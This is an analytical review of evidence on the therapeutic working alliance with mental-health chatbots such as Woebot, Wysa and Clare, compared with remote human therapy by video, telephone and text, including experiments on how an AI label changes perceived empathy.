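In the CanRelax study, 117 people rated their alliance at week 4. Their ratings averaged 2.79 for tasks, 3.46 for goals and 4.04 for the bond. Each part has the same number of items, so the overall score is the average of the three, 3.43.

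People liked Lumy but were much less sure that what they did with the app would change anything. The overall score of 3.43 doesn't show this difference, because an app that scored 3.43 on all three parts would have the same total but quite different problems. A designer who saw only the overall score might try to make the chatbot warmer, when the exercises, or the explanation of how they help, need improving. Higher task and goal scores, more than higher bond scores, were also associated with lower distress later.

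The bond score also has a ceiling effect. The upper quartile was 5.00, so at least a quarter of the participants gave Lumy the highest rating on all four bond items. Among these participants, the scale can't distinguish someone who finds Lumy pleasant from someone who would struggle without it, and it can't record further growth in their bond. The ceiling effect also tends to weaken correlations between the bond score and other measures.

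### The scores for Woebot, Wysa and Clare

| Chatbot | Who rated it | When | Task | Goal | Bond | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woebot | 36,070 of 177,212 eligible users | Within 5 days | 2.99 | 3.25 | 3.84 | 3.36 |
| Wysa | 1,205 of 67,215 invited users | Within 5 days | 3.33 | 3.62 | 3.98 | 3.64 |
| Clare | 348 of 527 people surveyed | After 3 to 5 days | 3.74 | 3.73 | 3.82 | 3.76 |

Only 348 of the 527 Clare users rated the alliance, though the score of 3.76 often appears beside the larger number. For Woebot, about one in five eligible users answered. For Wysa it was fewer than one in fifty, partly because the researchers kept only people whose answers suggested depression or anxiety. People who had already deleted the app in disappointment presumably didn't answer.

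These ratings are first impressions, since users needed to complete only one introductory call, of roughly three to six minutes, before rating Clare. That seems too short for anyone to agree on goals and tasks in Bordin's sense.

The scores are also weak evidence about the best current systems. Woebot followed scripts. Wysa, when it was studied in late 2021, interpreted what users typed but answered with text that its staff had written. Only Clare used a language model to converse, and that was between November 2023 and April 2024.

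Darcy and colleagues called Woebot's bonds "human-level" after comparing its bond score of 3.84 with scores of 4.0 from individual therapy and 3.8 from group therapy. They ran no statistical test, and the human figures came from other patients, two to eight weeks into treatment. They also compared only the bond, where Woebot did best. In week 2, the group-therapy patients gave their therapists 3.27 for tasks and 3.77 for goals. Woebot scored about the same as those therapists on the bond, but 0.28 lower on tasks and 0.52 lower on goals. If an alliance is mainly about working together, the differences on tasks and goals matter more than the similar bond scores.

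### Where the 3.45 cut-off comes from

All three chatbot teams describe scores of 3.45 or more as "high". The number comes from Jasper, Weise and colleagues (2014), in *The working alliance in a randomized controlled trial*, a study of people with chronic tinnitus (persistent ringing in the ears). The alliance analysis covered 64 people, 26 who attended group therapy and 38 who worked through texts online and exchanged messages with a human therapist about once a week.

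Jasper and colleagues found no suitable norms for the WAI-SR, so they based their own labels on the form's five answer options. They called scores from 1.00 to 2.44 low, 2.45 to 3.44 medium, and 3.45 to 5.00 high. They didn't check whether patients with high scores recovered better or stayed in treatment longer. The labels were a reasonable way to describe a small study, but later authors have treated 3.45 as though it marked the point at which a relationship becomes strong.

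On this scale, Woebot's bond score is high but its total is medium. CanRelax has a high score for goals (3.46) and a medium total (3.43), but the 0.03-point difference is too small to base a product decision on.

In the tinnitus study, online patients rated their bond with their therapist at 1.92 in week 2, 1.95 in week 5 and 3.84 in week 9. Woebot's users also rated their bond with it at 3.84, but within five days. It would be odd if a scripted program had formed as strong a bond in five days as a trained person did in nine weeks.

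Some of the online patients told the researchers that they knew too little about the therapist to answer. They knew a particular person was at the other end, who might or might not like them, and they seem to have held back until they had evidence. With Woebot, there was no person for users to misjudge. More frequent contact may also explain part of the difference, since Woebot offered a short conversation every day. We can't tell from these two studies how much each explanation matters, but if the first is right, the same bond items measure different things in the two settings.

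### Who is still there to answer

Schäfer, Krause and Köhler (2026), in *Engagement, Feasibility, and Perceived Alliance*, followed the 348 active users of Clare for eight weeks. To stay in the analysis, people had to keep using Clare at least occasionally and complete the questionnaires. At week 4, 53 of the 348 (15.2%) met these criteria, and at week 8, 21 (6.0%) did.

People who reported a stronger alliance with Clare in the first week were more likely to be gone by the fourth, which pulled down the average among those who remained. The early scores of all 348 users averaged 3.76. The 53 who stayed for four weeks had averaged 3.20, and the 21 who stayed for eight had averaged 2.91. The 295 who dropped out of the analysis had therefore averaged about 3.86.

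Among the 53 people who gave both ratings, the average rose from 3.20 to 3.40 at week 4, though the confidence interval for the change (−0.01 to 0.42) just includes zero. Comparing the week 4 average with the original 3.76 would misleadingly suggest that the alliance had weakened. The 21 people who stayed for eight weeks averaged 3.34 at the end, still short of "high". On the mARM, where researchers treat 5 as the start of a strong alliance, the same 21 averaged 4.96.

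Distress may explain who left. The people who left had been more distressed at the start. In the first survey, more depressed and anxious users rated the alliance higher (a correlation of 0.37), as did lonelier users (0.25). Perhaps their early ratings reflected how much they hoped to get from Clare. In the CanRelax study, people who expected more of the app before they began also reported a stronger alliance with it four weeks later, which fits this explanation.

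The exact figures should be read with some caution. The eight-week group should be a subset of the four-week group, yet it includes three people from Germany and the four-week group includes none. A few such errors don't overturn a difference as large as 3.76 versus 2.91, but they are a reason to check the result in a second study.

Wysa's follow-up has the same weakness. Of the 1,205 people who rated their alliance with Wysa, 226 did so again three days later, and the total score went from 3.64 to 3.75. Beatty and colleagues write that the scores improved, although the difference was not significant in their own tests. The first score also includes 979 people who are missing from the second. Given the Clare results, we can't assume that their absence raised the second score or that it lowered it. Reporting the first scores of the people who answered twice, as the Clare follow-up did, would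 solve this problem.

### Whether the same score means the same thing

Papers on chatbots often defend the WAI-SR by reporting its internal consistency. In the Woebot study this was 0.89 out of a maximum of 1, a good result, which means that people who rated some items highly tended to rate the rest highly too. This doesn't show that the items measure an alliance, because a questionnaire about how much people like an app would probably be just as consistent.

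To compare alliance scores for chatbots and therapists, researchers need **measurement invariance**. This means that two people with equally strong alliances would answer an item in the same way, even if one was rating a human and the other a program. To test for it, researchers would give the same items to therapy clients and chatbot users and check whether the answers correlate in the same pattern in both groups. They would then look for items, probably including "likes me" and "respects me", on which one group scores higher than its other answers predict.

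In the 2026 follow-up, Schäfer and colleagues are uncertain whether the WAI-SR and the mARM capture equivalent processes with AI. They suggest that the ratings may reflect expectations, satisfaction, or a habit of treating the chatbot as human. Users rated Woebot's bond at 3.84, but the claim that Woebot forms human-level bonds is a guess until somebody shows that the scales do capture equivalent processes.

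All of these ratings also come only from the user. The WAI-SR has a version for therapists, so a therapist who thinks things are going well can find out that her client disagrees and has given her a 2. Jasper and colleagues regretted not having used the therapist version, though they cite earlier research in which clients' ratings predicted results better than therapists' did. A chatbot can't supply this second opinion. A language model could fill in the therapist's form, but its answers would just be more generated text. The best substitute is to have a person read the transcripts and check whether the goals that the user reports ever came up.

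The two oldest studies have clear company ties. The Woebot paper's five authors all worked for the chatbot's maker, which does not share the data, and two of the Wysa paper's four authors worked for Wysa. The first Clare paper lists the chatbot's developer among its authors' affiliations. The follow-up does not list the developer, and its authors state that the company had no access to the research data.

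Commercial interest alone probably doesn't explain the high scores. The CanRelax team, which works mainly at universities and hospitals in Zurich, found a bond of 4.04, higher than Woebot's, though it had developed the app itself. Commercial interest is more likely to influence what authors emphasise. Darcy and colleagues openly reported the total of 3.36, but put the bond in their title.

### What people say in their own words

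Researchers can also ask open questions. Ashur and colleagues did this with parents who had finished a digital course on handling difficult behaviour in young children. Of the 64 who gave usable answers, 51 described something about the tasks, 37 a sense of relating to the program or the people behind it, and 21 a feeling of accountability. Seven mentioned goals, and nobody mentioned a bond. The course wasn't a chatbot, and the questions invited parents to talk about what had been useful, so this result doesn't refute Woebot's bond score of 3.84. But it suggests that some people who rate a bond on a questionnaire would never have mentioned one unprompted.

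Chatbot users sometimes bring up their relationship with the chatbot. Beatty and colleagues searched Wysa's transcripts for phrases such as "thank you" and "love you", and examined the conversations of 950 users with relevant wording. They found gratitude in 212 of them and people addressing Wysa as a person in 87, while 15 users complained that it didn't understand. Much of the gratitude may be politeness, but one person wrote, "You're the only person that helps me and listens to my problems". That user would score 5 for the bond on the WAI-SR, the same as a user who had a pleasant chat.

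In a diary study, Xu and colleagues asked 26 students in Auckland to use Woebot and Wysa for two weeks each, in random order. The students saved screenshots of moments that affected them and discussed them in weekly interviews. From these accounts, the researchers classified 18 students as having formed a bond or a "light bond" with at least one chatbot. One student with a light bond "actually kind of missed" Woebot after stopping. The other eight had no bond with either chatbot and described them in terms such as "just a tool".

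Several students bonded with only one of the two chatbots, Woebot or Wysa, and their reasons had a lot to do with who led the conversation. Woebot chose the topics and usually offered ready-made replies. One student liked this because it kept the chat focused. Another had to discuss a subject that didn't interest them and said, "I felt very disregarded because I didn't have a choice." Wysa let people type freely and waited for them to begin, which suited students who had something to say but frustrated one who didn't. Some wanted to lead on bad days and be led on ordinary ones, while others wanted the reverse. Useful advice, a caring tone and privacy also mattered.

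No WAI-SR item covers who leads the conversation, so a questionnaire study would have missed the complaint that these students explained best. But the sample was small, all the students had volunteered out of interest in mental health chatbots, and the interviewers asked them to describe "the relationship" with the chatbot, which implied that there was one.

Xu and several of the same colleagues then tried to turn such accounts into a measure, and presented the work in 2026 at CHI, a conference on how people use computers. According to the CHI 2026 map's summary of *Affective and Goal-Oriented Factors of Relationship Formation in the Digital Therapeutic Alliance*, 56 people used Wysa and another chatbot, Youper, over four weeks. The researchers found two groups of answers that rose and fell together, which they named affective support and goal-oriented assistance. Control over the conversation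 also contributed to the relationship. Trust and satisfaction seemed to accompany good support rather than produce the relationship.

The first factor resembles Bordin's bond. The second seems to combine his goals and tasks, which would make sense if users don't distinguish between a chatbot's purpose and what it has them do. The result is provisional, because 56 people is a small sample for this kind of analysis and the two chatbots were similar. Neither had a memory, for instance, so nobody could rate whether the chatbot remembered what they had agreed.

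A questionnaire built on these two factors would suit chatbots better than the WAI-SR does, but it would still need an item on whether the user changed the plan or could have changed it.

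## Testing whether the therapist must be in the room

Therapy by video, telephone or text message keeps the human therapist but removes the shared room. Studies of this remote therapy, or telehealth, can therefore test whether an alliance requires being in the same room, though telephone and text therapy also remove other parts of presence.

| Therapy | Shared room | Live contact | Visible face | Human at the other end |
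|---|---|---|---|---|
| In person | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Video | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Telephone | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Text messages | No | No | No | Yes |

A therapist who isn't in the room can't touch the patient. Talking therapies seldom depend on touch, so we can't learn from these studies how much it matters to someone learning to walk again after a hip fracture.

### Video and a failed non-inferiority test

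*Working alliance and outcome effectiveness in videoconferencing psychotherapy* (Norwood, Moghaddam and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 12 studies of cognitive behavioural therapy and related treatments by video, all of which reported a good alliance. The team could pool only four randomised trials comparing video with in-person therapy. In these, alliance was lower by video, with a standardised mean difference (SMD) of −0.30. The 95% interval ran from −0.67 to 0.07, extending below the non-inferiority margin of −0.50.

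Three conclusions might follow from such a result, and each requires something different of the interval:

| Conclusion | Where the interval must lie | Is −0.67 to 0.07 there? |
|---|---|---|
| Video is non-inferior | Entirely above −0.50 | No, it reaches down to −0.67 |
| Video is worse | Entirely below 0 | No, it reaches up to 0.07 |
| Video is worse by more than the margin | Entirely below −0.50 | No, most of it lies above −0.50 |

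So the four trials leave open whether the alliance by video is much weaker than in person, slightly weaker or no weaker. Norwood and colleagues nevertheless write that it "was inferior", which confuses failing to show that video is good enough with showing that it isn't.

The averages that Norwood and colleagues report for each trial further weaken the conclusion that video is inferior. They give an SMD of about −0.76 in a trial with people who had bulimia or a similar eating disorder, but only −0.07, −0.23 and 0.03 in the other three. Pooling those three alone gives −0.11, with an interval from −0.42 to 0.19, which would meet the standard for non-inferiority. Norwood and colleagues did repeat their analysis without one trial, but they left out the lowest-quality trial, not the one with the unusual result.

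In the bulimia trial, clients reported no difference between video and in-person therapy, but their therapists did, and the pooled figure mixes the two sets of ratings. The gap was less than 5 points, but it looks large because the spread was only about 6. Another study in the review used the same questionnaire and had a spread of 23 to 25. With that spread, the same gap would be a standardized difference of about 0.2. The verdict on video depends too heavily on this one trial to be reliable, but it would be wrong to drop the trial because it is inconvenient and then conclude that video passes.

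For symptoms, the pooled difference was −0.03, with an interval from −0.45 to 0.40. Positive numbers mean that video did worse, so video passes because the upper end of the interval is below the margin of 0.50. But that margin is generous. Norwood and colleagues chose it because clinicians often treat half a standard deviation as a meaningful difference. They also checked that it was smaller than the benefit of cognitive behavioural therapy over inactive treatment, which they cautiously estimated at 0.56. If the benefit is that small, a treatment could fall short by 0.49 and still pass, despite losing most of its benefit.

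### Why symptoms could match when the alliance is in doubt

A seemingly worse alliance is compatible with equal improvement in symptoms, though Norwood and colleagues found the combination puzzling. Suppose the alliance correlates at 0.3 with improvement, entirely because it causes improvement. A shortfall of 0.30 in the alliance would then reduce improvement by 0.3 × 0.30 = 0.09 standard deviations, or less if the link is weaker in remote therapy. An interval from −0.45 to 0.40 is too wide to distinguish that reduction from zero.

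They also suggest that clients feel more in control at their own end of the screen than in the therapist's office, and that this makes up for a weaker alliance. This is possible, but nobody measured it. In the trials that had an in-person group and gave the location, patients still travelled to a clinic or research building to sit in front of the screen, even though the therapist wasn't in the room with them.

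A larger meta-analysis suggests that the puzzle is mostly an effect of small numbers. *Therapeutic alliance in videoconferencing psychotherapy compared to psychotherapy in person* (Seuling and colleagues, 2024) pooled 18 publications and found a difference of −0.09 (interval −0.26 to 0.07) in patients' ratings and 0.04 (−0.17 to 0.25) in therapists' ratings. Both intervals lie well above a margin of −0.50, and they would also meet a stricter margin of −0.30. These are averages, though, so a minority of patients could still do much worse by video.

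Results from ordinary practice are similar. *Therapeutic alliance and clinical outcomes in teletherapy and in-person psychotherapy* (2023) matched 479 clients of a university counselling centre who had remote therapy during the COVID-19 pandemic with 479 who had attended in person before it. Both the alliance and the outcome were non-inferior with remote therapy. Matching couldn't remove the effects of the pandemic itself, which may have made the remote clients more distressed, or more grateful for any help at all.

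### Recovery by video

Many more trials have compared video with in-person therapy on symptoms than on the alliance. Thomas, McDonald and colleagues (2021), in *Review of the current empirical literature on using videoconferencing*, found 15 randomised trials that compared the two, nine of them with a formal test of non-inferiority or equivalence. They judge video no less effective for three treatments for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) or depression. In one trial, 232 veterans received therapy either by video at home or in person, and video was non-inferior after treatment and three and twelve months later. Because the video group stayed at home, this trial is a better test of therapy without a visit than trials held in clinics.

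The individual results are more mixed than that summary. In a trial with 207 veterans, video passed on the main clinical interview at six months but not immediately after therapy. In another trial, with 149 women who had PTSD, participants rated the alliance slightly lower by video at session 2, but not at session 6 or 12. They did about as much of their homework by video as in person (77% against 80%). Any early effect of video on the alliance seems to fade within a few weeks.

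Depression is the main exception. *Evidence-based telehealth interventions for post-traumatic stress disorder, depression, and anxiety*, another meta-analysis, found almost no difference for PTSD (0.06, interval −0.17 to 0.28), but in-person therapy did better for depression, by 0.28 (0.03 to 0.54). The evidence for depression was low quality, and the interval barely excludes zero. Still, a clinic that mainly treats depressed people shouldn't assume that results from veterans with PTSD apply to its patients.

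*Telehealth Versus Face-to-face Psychotherapy for Less Common Mental Health Conditions* (Greenwood, Krzyzaniak and colleagues, 2022) pooled trials comparing face-to-face therapy with therapy by video or telephone. Symptoms after treatment hardly differed (0.05, interval −0.17 to 0.27). For therapists' ratings of the alliance, the interval ran from −0.91 to 0.59, too wide to show whether the alliance was better, worse or about the same. Greenwood and colleagues rightly conclude that there is "insufficient evidence of a difference", which is a much weaker claim than that the two are the same.

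### The telephone

In telephone therapy, patient and therapist can't see each other and don't share a room. *The therapeutic relationship in in‐person, video call, and telephone psychotherapy sessions* (Stefana, Fazia and Nova, 2026) compares ratings from 1,175 adults in various kinds of individual therapy. The patients filled in questionnaires after 746 sessions in person, 1,037 by video and 149 by telephone. They rated the alliance about equally in person and by video, and reported ruptures and repairs about equally often. They rated telephone sessions lower on goals, tasks and bond, by 0.21 to 0.25 compared with in-person sessions and 0.34 to 0.37 compared with video.

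The study's design can't show that an alliance needs a visible face, because patients weren't randomly assigned to the telephone. A patient might ring because she feels too ill to be seen or because her video connection has failed, and either could lower her rating. Stefana and colleagues reweighted the sessions to make the groups more comparable, but reweighting can only adjust for recorded differences. There were also few telephone sessions. Telephone sessions scored further below video sessions than below in-person ones, so video must have scored slightly higher than meeting in person. It would be odd if meeting by video instead of in person improved an alliance, so differences between the patients probably explain part of the result.

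A randomised trial avoids this problem. Stiles-Shields, Kwasny and colleagues (2014), in *Therapeutic Alliance in Face-to-Face and Telephone-Administered Cognitive Behavioral Therapy*, assigned 325 people with depression to 18 sessions by telephone or in person. Neither clients' nor therapists' ratings of the alliance differed significantly between the two formats at week 4 or week 14. The largest difference was roughly 0.2 standard deviations, so the trial doesn't exclude a small gap like the one between telephone and in-person sessions in Stefana's study. It does make a large gap unlikely, at least when telephone sessions are planned from the start rather than used as a fallback.

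The same trial produced the best evidence that being in the room might matter. The Hospitalist's *Phone Therapy for Depression Boosts Treatment Adherence* reports that fewer people dropped out of the telephone treatment, but those treated in person were less depressed six months later. *Auch per Telefon wirksam*, a German summary of the trial, gives average scores of 12.14 for the in-person group and 15.06 for the telephone group on the Hamilton scale, a clinician's rating of depression.

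Crawford-Faucher offers two explanations in *Tips from Other Journals*. Attending sessions in person, or the human contact there, may make people more resilient once therapy ends, or the telephone may keep people in treatment who are more likely to get worse afterwards. The second explanation fits the telephone group's lower dropout rate, since some of these people might have given up on a treatment that required travel. The trial doesn't show which explanation is right. Alliance ratings wouldn't have revealed the problem, because they were similar in the two groups and didn't predict depression during the follow-up.

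Other trials of telephone therapy for depression had more reassuring immediate results. *Analysis of the Components of a Cognitive-Behavioral Intervention* cites a meta-analysis that found no significant difference between telephone therapy and other active treatments, including in-person therapy.

### How therapists rate remote work

Therapists have often been more doubtful about video than their clients have. Norwood and colleagues describe a 2005 study by Rees and Stone in which psychologists rated the alliance lower in a video session than in an in-person session with identical content.

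Experience may have changed this. In *Therapists' perception of the working alliance, real relationship and therapeutic presence* (2023), 826 therapists rated their typical work by video and in person. They reported the same quality of alliance in both, but less "therapeutic presence" by video. Therapeutic presence here means a therapist's sense of being fully in the moment with a patient, not a shared room or a visible face. Therapists who work mainly with emotions and the relationship noticed the loss more than cognitive behavioural therapists did. Therapists who were required to work by video also reported a bigger drop in the alliance.

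The therapists compared the two kinds of work from memory rather than rating particular sessions. The survey also dates from spring 2022, when most of them and their patients still wore masks in face-to-face sessions. This may have favoured video, where they could see each other's whole faces.

If therapists can feel less present and still rate the alliance just as highly, it may not depend much on that feeling. They may also have tried harder. Thomas and colleagues mention therapists who exaggerated their gestures and checked more often what a client meant. When the picture is poor, a therapist might ask "Did that upset you?" instead of relying on body language, and asking might work better for agreeing on goals.

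### Text messages from a human therapist

Text therapy also removes live contact, since a patient can write at midnight and the therapist can answer in the morning. Trials usually compare it with video therapy, so they can show whether messaging works about as well as video, but not directly whether it works as well as meeting in person.

The largest trial, *Message-Based vs Video-Based Psychotherapy for Depression* (Pullmann, Rouvere and colleagues, 2025), assigned 850 adults to either exchange messages with a therapist or have weekly video sessions. Messaging therapists replied between 15 minutes and 14 hours after a patient wrote. Both groups began at about 14.4 on the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire. By week 5, the messaging group was at 9.2 and the video group at 9.7, and 21.3% of people had left the video treatment, compared with 13.2% for messaging. The researchers had expected messaging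 to lead to better results, but it didn't. Because the trial tested for superiority, the similar scores don't formally prove that messaging is as good as video.

The alliance results are harder to interpret, because Pullmann and colleagues compared messages with video separately for people who had already improved and people who hadn't. Among those who had, the alliance didn't differ significantly between messages and video. Among those who hadn't, people using messages rated it about half a standard deviation lower at week 4 than those using video. The researchers then added video sessions for these message users, and by week 10 the gap was about a quarter of a standard deviation. They take this as support for a link between video and a stronger alliance, and suggest that future research might explore building the alliance early in treatment, such as by including a video session.

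The evidence that video itself strengthened the alliance is weak. Patients were randomly assigned to messages or video, but whether they improved was not random. Those still unwell in the two groups may therefore have differed, particularly as more people had already left the video group. The added video may also not have caused the narrowing, since alliance ratings did not rise significantly in any group.

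*Comparing Message-Based Psychotherapy to Once-Weekly, Video-Based Psychotherapy for Moderate Depression* (Song, Litvin and colleagues, 2023), a smaller trial by some of the same researchers, found no significant difference in the alliance among 83 people. The estimated difference was −0.15, but its interval ran from −0.75 to 0.44, wider than the one that failed Norwood's test. Patients in the messaging group could send audio and video recordings as well as text. Some researchers in both trials were affiliated with the messaging company Talkspace.

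An older review, *The Therapeutic Relationship in E-Therapy for Mental Health*, concluded from studies of text-based therapy that the alliance seemed at least equivalent to that in face-to-face therapy, though it described the research as being at an early stage. But a bond doesn't always form quickly over text, as the low early ratings from the online tinnitus patients showed. More frequent or better replies may help.

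In focus groups for *An Integrative Engagement Model of Digital Psychotherapy*, people who had used text therapy said they judged their therapist from the first few messages. One complained, "I kept getting the same cookie-cutter, candy-canned messages!" Another was surprised at how thoroughly the therapist had understood everything in the first message and asked pointed questions about it. Both had human therapists, but only the second could tell that the therapist had read what they wrote.

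### The patients these trials left out

Most of these trials were limited to people who were likely to be safe to treat remotely. Pullmann and colleagues excluded people who were actively suicidal, had a diagnosis of psychosis or said they had difficulty using messages or video. Song and colleagues also excluded people with bipolar disorder or a substance use disorder, and anyone who wasn't computer literate. According to NEJM Clinician, the researchers in the telephone trial excluded patients with other psychiatric disorders, dementia, substance abuse or severe suicidality.

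The reviews have the same gap. Thomas and colleagues found no study of video therapy for severe and complex mental health problems, and Greenwood and colleagues found no eligible trial for schizophrenia or bipolar disorder. Thomas's review does include one trial that gave therapy over Skype to housebound adults over 50 with depression. But the average age in Pullmann's trial was 34, and it would be unwise to apply its results to a man of 88 who is hard of hearing and has never sent a text.

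These gaps matter more for a chatbot than for a remote therapist. In both messaging trials, a clinician interviewed people before treatment and could turn away those who needed something else. Anyone can open a general-purpose chatbot, including people all of these trials would have excluded.

### What telehealth can show about AI

Many adults with depression, anxiety or PTSD form a working alliance with a therapist by video, and probably by telephone, so a helper's absence from the room doesn't by itself rule out an alliance with a disembodied AI. Many also recover through written messages, without live contact, although the evidence about their alliance is weaker.

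These trials don't show that people would do the same with software, because every group had a human therapist. The results would look the same even if a human were essential. A chatbot also removes the person but restores the quick replies that text therapy lacks, so it isn't simply the next step after text therapy.

The best argument for extending the results to chatbots is that a patient in text therapy receives only words from the therapist. If she forms an alliance and gets better, the words must be enough, so a chatbot that wrote the same words would work as well. This assumes that a chatbot would write the same words and that words have the same effect whoever sends them.

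A clinic can check transcripts to see whether a chatbot writes the same words as a therapist, and a generative chatbot can certainly ask pointed questions about what someone wrote. It is much harder to determine whether it matters who sends the words. In *Remote Psychotherapy during the COVID-19 Pandemic*, 98 Austrian therapists (45% of respondents) described relationships that grew stronger when they moved their sessions online, because patients saw that their therapist was still there for them. One therapist summed up the patients' reaction as "She doesn't leave me alone". Patients were grateful that their therapist had continued when she could have stopped, and a program that sent the same messages would not have given them that reason for gratitude.

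Besides writing to patients, the therapists in Song's trial were trained to recognise a crisis and could refer a patient to a hospital. Their patients could reasonably rely on this even if they never needed it. Online programmes with little or no human support come closer to testing what happens without a therapist. The direct test would keep the words identical and change only who sends them, or who the patient believes sent them.

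## Testing whether care needs a human or a body

Online courses of cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) can be guided or unguided. In both, the patient reads a lesson each week and does the exercises. In a guided course, somebody also comments on her work or answers her questions. In an unguided one, she may get automatic reminders and help with a lost password, but nobody discusses the therapy with her. No helper is in the room with her in either kind of course, so comparing the two shows roughly what a human adds.

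Karyotaki, Efthimiou and colleagues (2021), in *Internet-based Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Depression*, analysed individual records of 8,107 patients from 39 trials. After treatment, people who took guided courses scored 0.8 points lower on the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire than those who took unguided ones (95% interval 0.2 to 1.4). Compared with a waiting list, unguided courses lowered scores by 2.5 points and guided courses by 3.3. Compared with usual care, the reductions were 0.9 and 1.7 points. Software alone therefore achieved about three quarters of the benefit of guided courses compared with a waiting list, but only about half compared with usual care.

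A guide mattered more to people who were more depressed. It made little or no difference to those with mild symptoms. Among those who began with moderately severe depression, 55% of guided patients at least halved their symptoms, compared with 40% of unguided ones. At six and twelve months, the analysis found no difference between guided and unguided courses. Perhaps guidance speeds up a recovery that would have come anyway, or perhaps too few trials followed people for that long.

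It is also hard to credit the 0.8-point difference to the human alone. Only five trials compared guided with unguided courses directly, and much of the estimate comes from trials that compared only one type with a control group. A guide also supplies extra words, such as comments on an exercise, which a generative chatbot can now write too. All the trials appeared by the start of 2019, so none of the unguided courses included such a chatbot.

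*Exploring the Role of Persuasive Design*, a meta-analysis of 34 trials, found similar results for software used without a human helper. Unguided courses for depression had a small benefit, with a standardised mean difference of 0.31, which fell to 0.22 after the researchers excluded trials at high risk of bias and adjusted for missing ones.

### Supportive accountability

In Karyotaki's analysis, guided patients also completed more of their sessions, 76% on average compared with 54% for unguided patients. *Supportive Accountability* (Mohr, Cuijpers and Lehman, 2011) proposes that people persist because they will have to answer to a coach whom they see as trustworthy, benevolent and expert. The coach should set clear expectations about the process, and the patient should have a say in them. For example, a coach might agree with the woman recovering from a broken hip that she will do her exercises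 on five days this week, and then ask her on Friday how it went.

This resembles Bordin's agreement on tasks, but adds that somebody will notice if she doesn't do them. *Application of the Supportive Accountability Model in Digital Health Interventions* (Kwok, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) lists the model's parts as accountability, bond and legitimacy. Legitimacy is the hardest part for a chatbot. It can ask about the exercises every Friday, but she may not care how it responds to her answer.

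The person who notices may not need to be a therapist. *Behind the Scenes of Online Therapeutic Feedback in Blended Therapy for Depression* cites an earlier review of online CBT, in which 72% of people completed courses with a therapist's guidance, 65% with only administrative support from staff, and 26% with no support. These figures come from different trials with different patients, so the gaps are only approximate. Still, Karyotaki and colleagues found no strong evidence that results depended on whether the guide was a lay helper, a student or a licensed therapist.

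It is less certain that accountability makes the difference. *Does Brief Telephone Support Improve Engagement With a Web-Based Weight Management Intervention?* reports a trial of coaching built on Mohr's model. People with a coach didn't feel significantly more accountable than people without one, though so many had stopped answering questionnaires that the trial could have missed a difference. Those without a coach already felt fairly accountable, perhaps to the website, which had them record their progress every week and gave tailored feedback, or perhaps to the researchers running the trial. Only the first explanation would suggest that people could feel accountable to a chatbot, and the trial can't separate the two.

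A clinic can use a chatbot before it is known whether care needs a human or a body. If a receptionist checks each patient's progress every Friday and the patient knows it, the patient is accountable to a person, and the chatbot can do the rest of the talking.

### The same words with a human or an AI label

Guided and unguided courses differ in what patients read as well as in whether a person guides them. Other experiments keep the text the same and change only its stated author.

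*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies in which 6,282 people described an emotional situation of their own and received a reply written by an AI. Those who were told that a human had written it rated it as more empathic and supportive than those who were told it came from an AI, and they felt more positive and fewer negative emotions afterwards. The effect came mainly from replies that emphasised sharing the person's feelings and caring about them, apparently because such statements mean less to people when the sender may feel nothing.

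The same happens with medical advice. *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* reports that 1,050 people found advice less empathic and less reliable if they thought an AI had written it, but no harder to understand.

But an AI may write better replies than a human. In *AI can help people feel heard* (2024), Yin, Jia and Wakslak varied both the real author of a reply and the stated author. Replies written by AI made people feel more heard, but the AI label made them feel less heard. According to *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, the two effects cancelled out, so correctly labelled AI and human replies did equally well.

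Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, question whether the label matters much. Their participants rated advice to someone whose relationship was in trouble, half of it written by people and half by GPT-4. In the first experiment, with 641 people, the label had no statistically significant effect. In the second, with 500 people and a reminder of the label on every page, the label lowered ratings of overall quality and of whether the author seemed to share the reader's feelings.

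The first experiment doesn't rule out a small penalty for the AI label. The average rating was lower under the AI label than under the human label in all eight comparisons, by 0.04 to 0.22 points on a five-point scale. The participants were also judging advice meant for somebody else, so they had less reason to care who had sent it.

Believing that comfort comes from an AI can even help. In *Judged by Humans, Comforted by Machines*, Raveendhran and Foulk (2026) asked people to imagine that a traffic jam had made them late for work. They heard a recording of a supervisor being rude to them, wrote about how it felt, and then all heard the same recorded message of comfort. Those who believed the message came from an AI were less afraid of being judged and less anxious than those who believed it came from a colleague. A second experiment, with 1,099 people, found the same when the human was a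 stranger on a support line.

| Experiment | People | Words that stayed the same | With the AI label (size of difference in standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubin and colleagues | 6,282 | AI replies about the person's own situation | Less empathic and supportive |
| *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, first study | 1,050 | Medical advice | Less empathic (0.27), less reliable (0.28) |
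| Festor and colleagues, second experiment | 500 | Relationship advice for someone else | Lower quality (0.26), less shared feeling (0.21) |
| Raveendhran and Foulk, first experiment | 600 | Comfort after an imagined telling-off | Less fear of judgement (0.44), less anxiety (0.57) |

Rubin's participants felt worse with an AI label while Raveendhran and Foulk's felt better, perhaps because their situations differed. Someone who has just been told off may dread a second person's opinion, while someone who is grieving may want another person to share the grief. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, and Raveendhran and Foulk collected the data for these two experiments in 2021, before most people had used a generative chatbot. They report that real conversations with an AI also reduced the fear of judgement.

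### What honesty costs

Telling people that they're talking to a chatbot therefore lowers their ratings of its empathy by perhaps a quarter of a standard deviation, and sometimes not at all. Better wording can make up for that. In Festor's first experiment, honestly labelled AI advice scored 3.91 for quality, while honestly labelled human advice scored 3.64. The human advice scored higher only on shared feeling, by 3.46 to 3.23. The human writers weren't therapists, and the researchers had picked texts that sounded especially human, so a clinic shouldn't expect the same margin. But these results give it little reason to hide that its chatbot is an AI.

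Hiding the AI's role may not work. Rubin and colleagues found that people who suspected an AI had helped write a "human" reply thought the reply less empathic and supportive. In the study of medical advice, the label "human + AI" did no better than the label "AI". Once patients guess that a chatbot wrote the messages a clinician signs, she will therefore lose much of the benefit of a human name, and patients may also have less trust in the messages she wrote herself.

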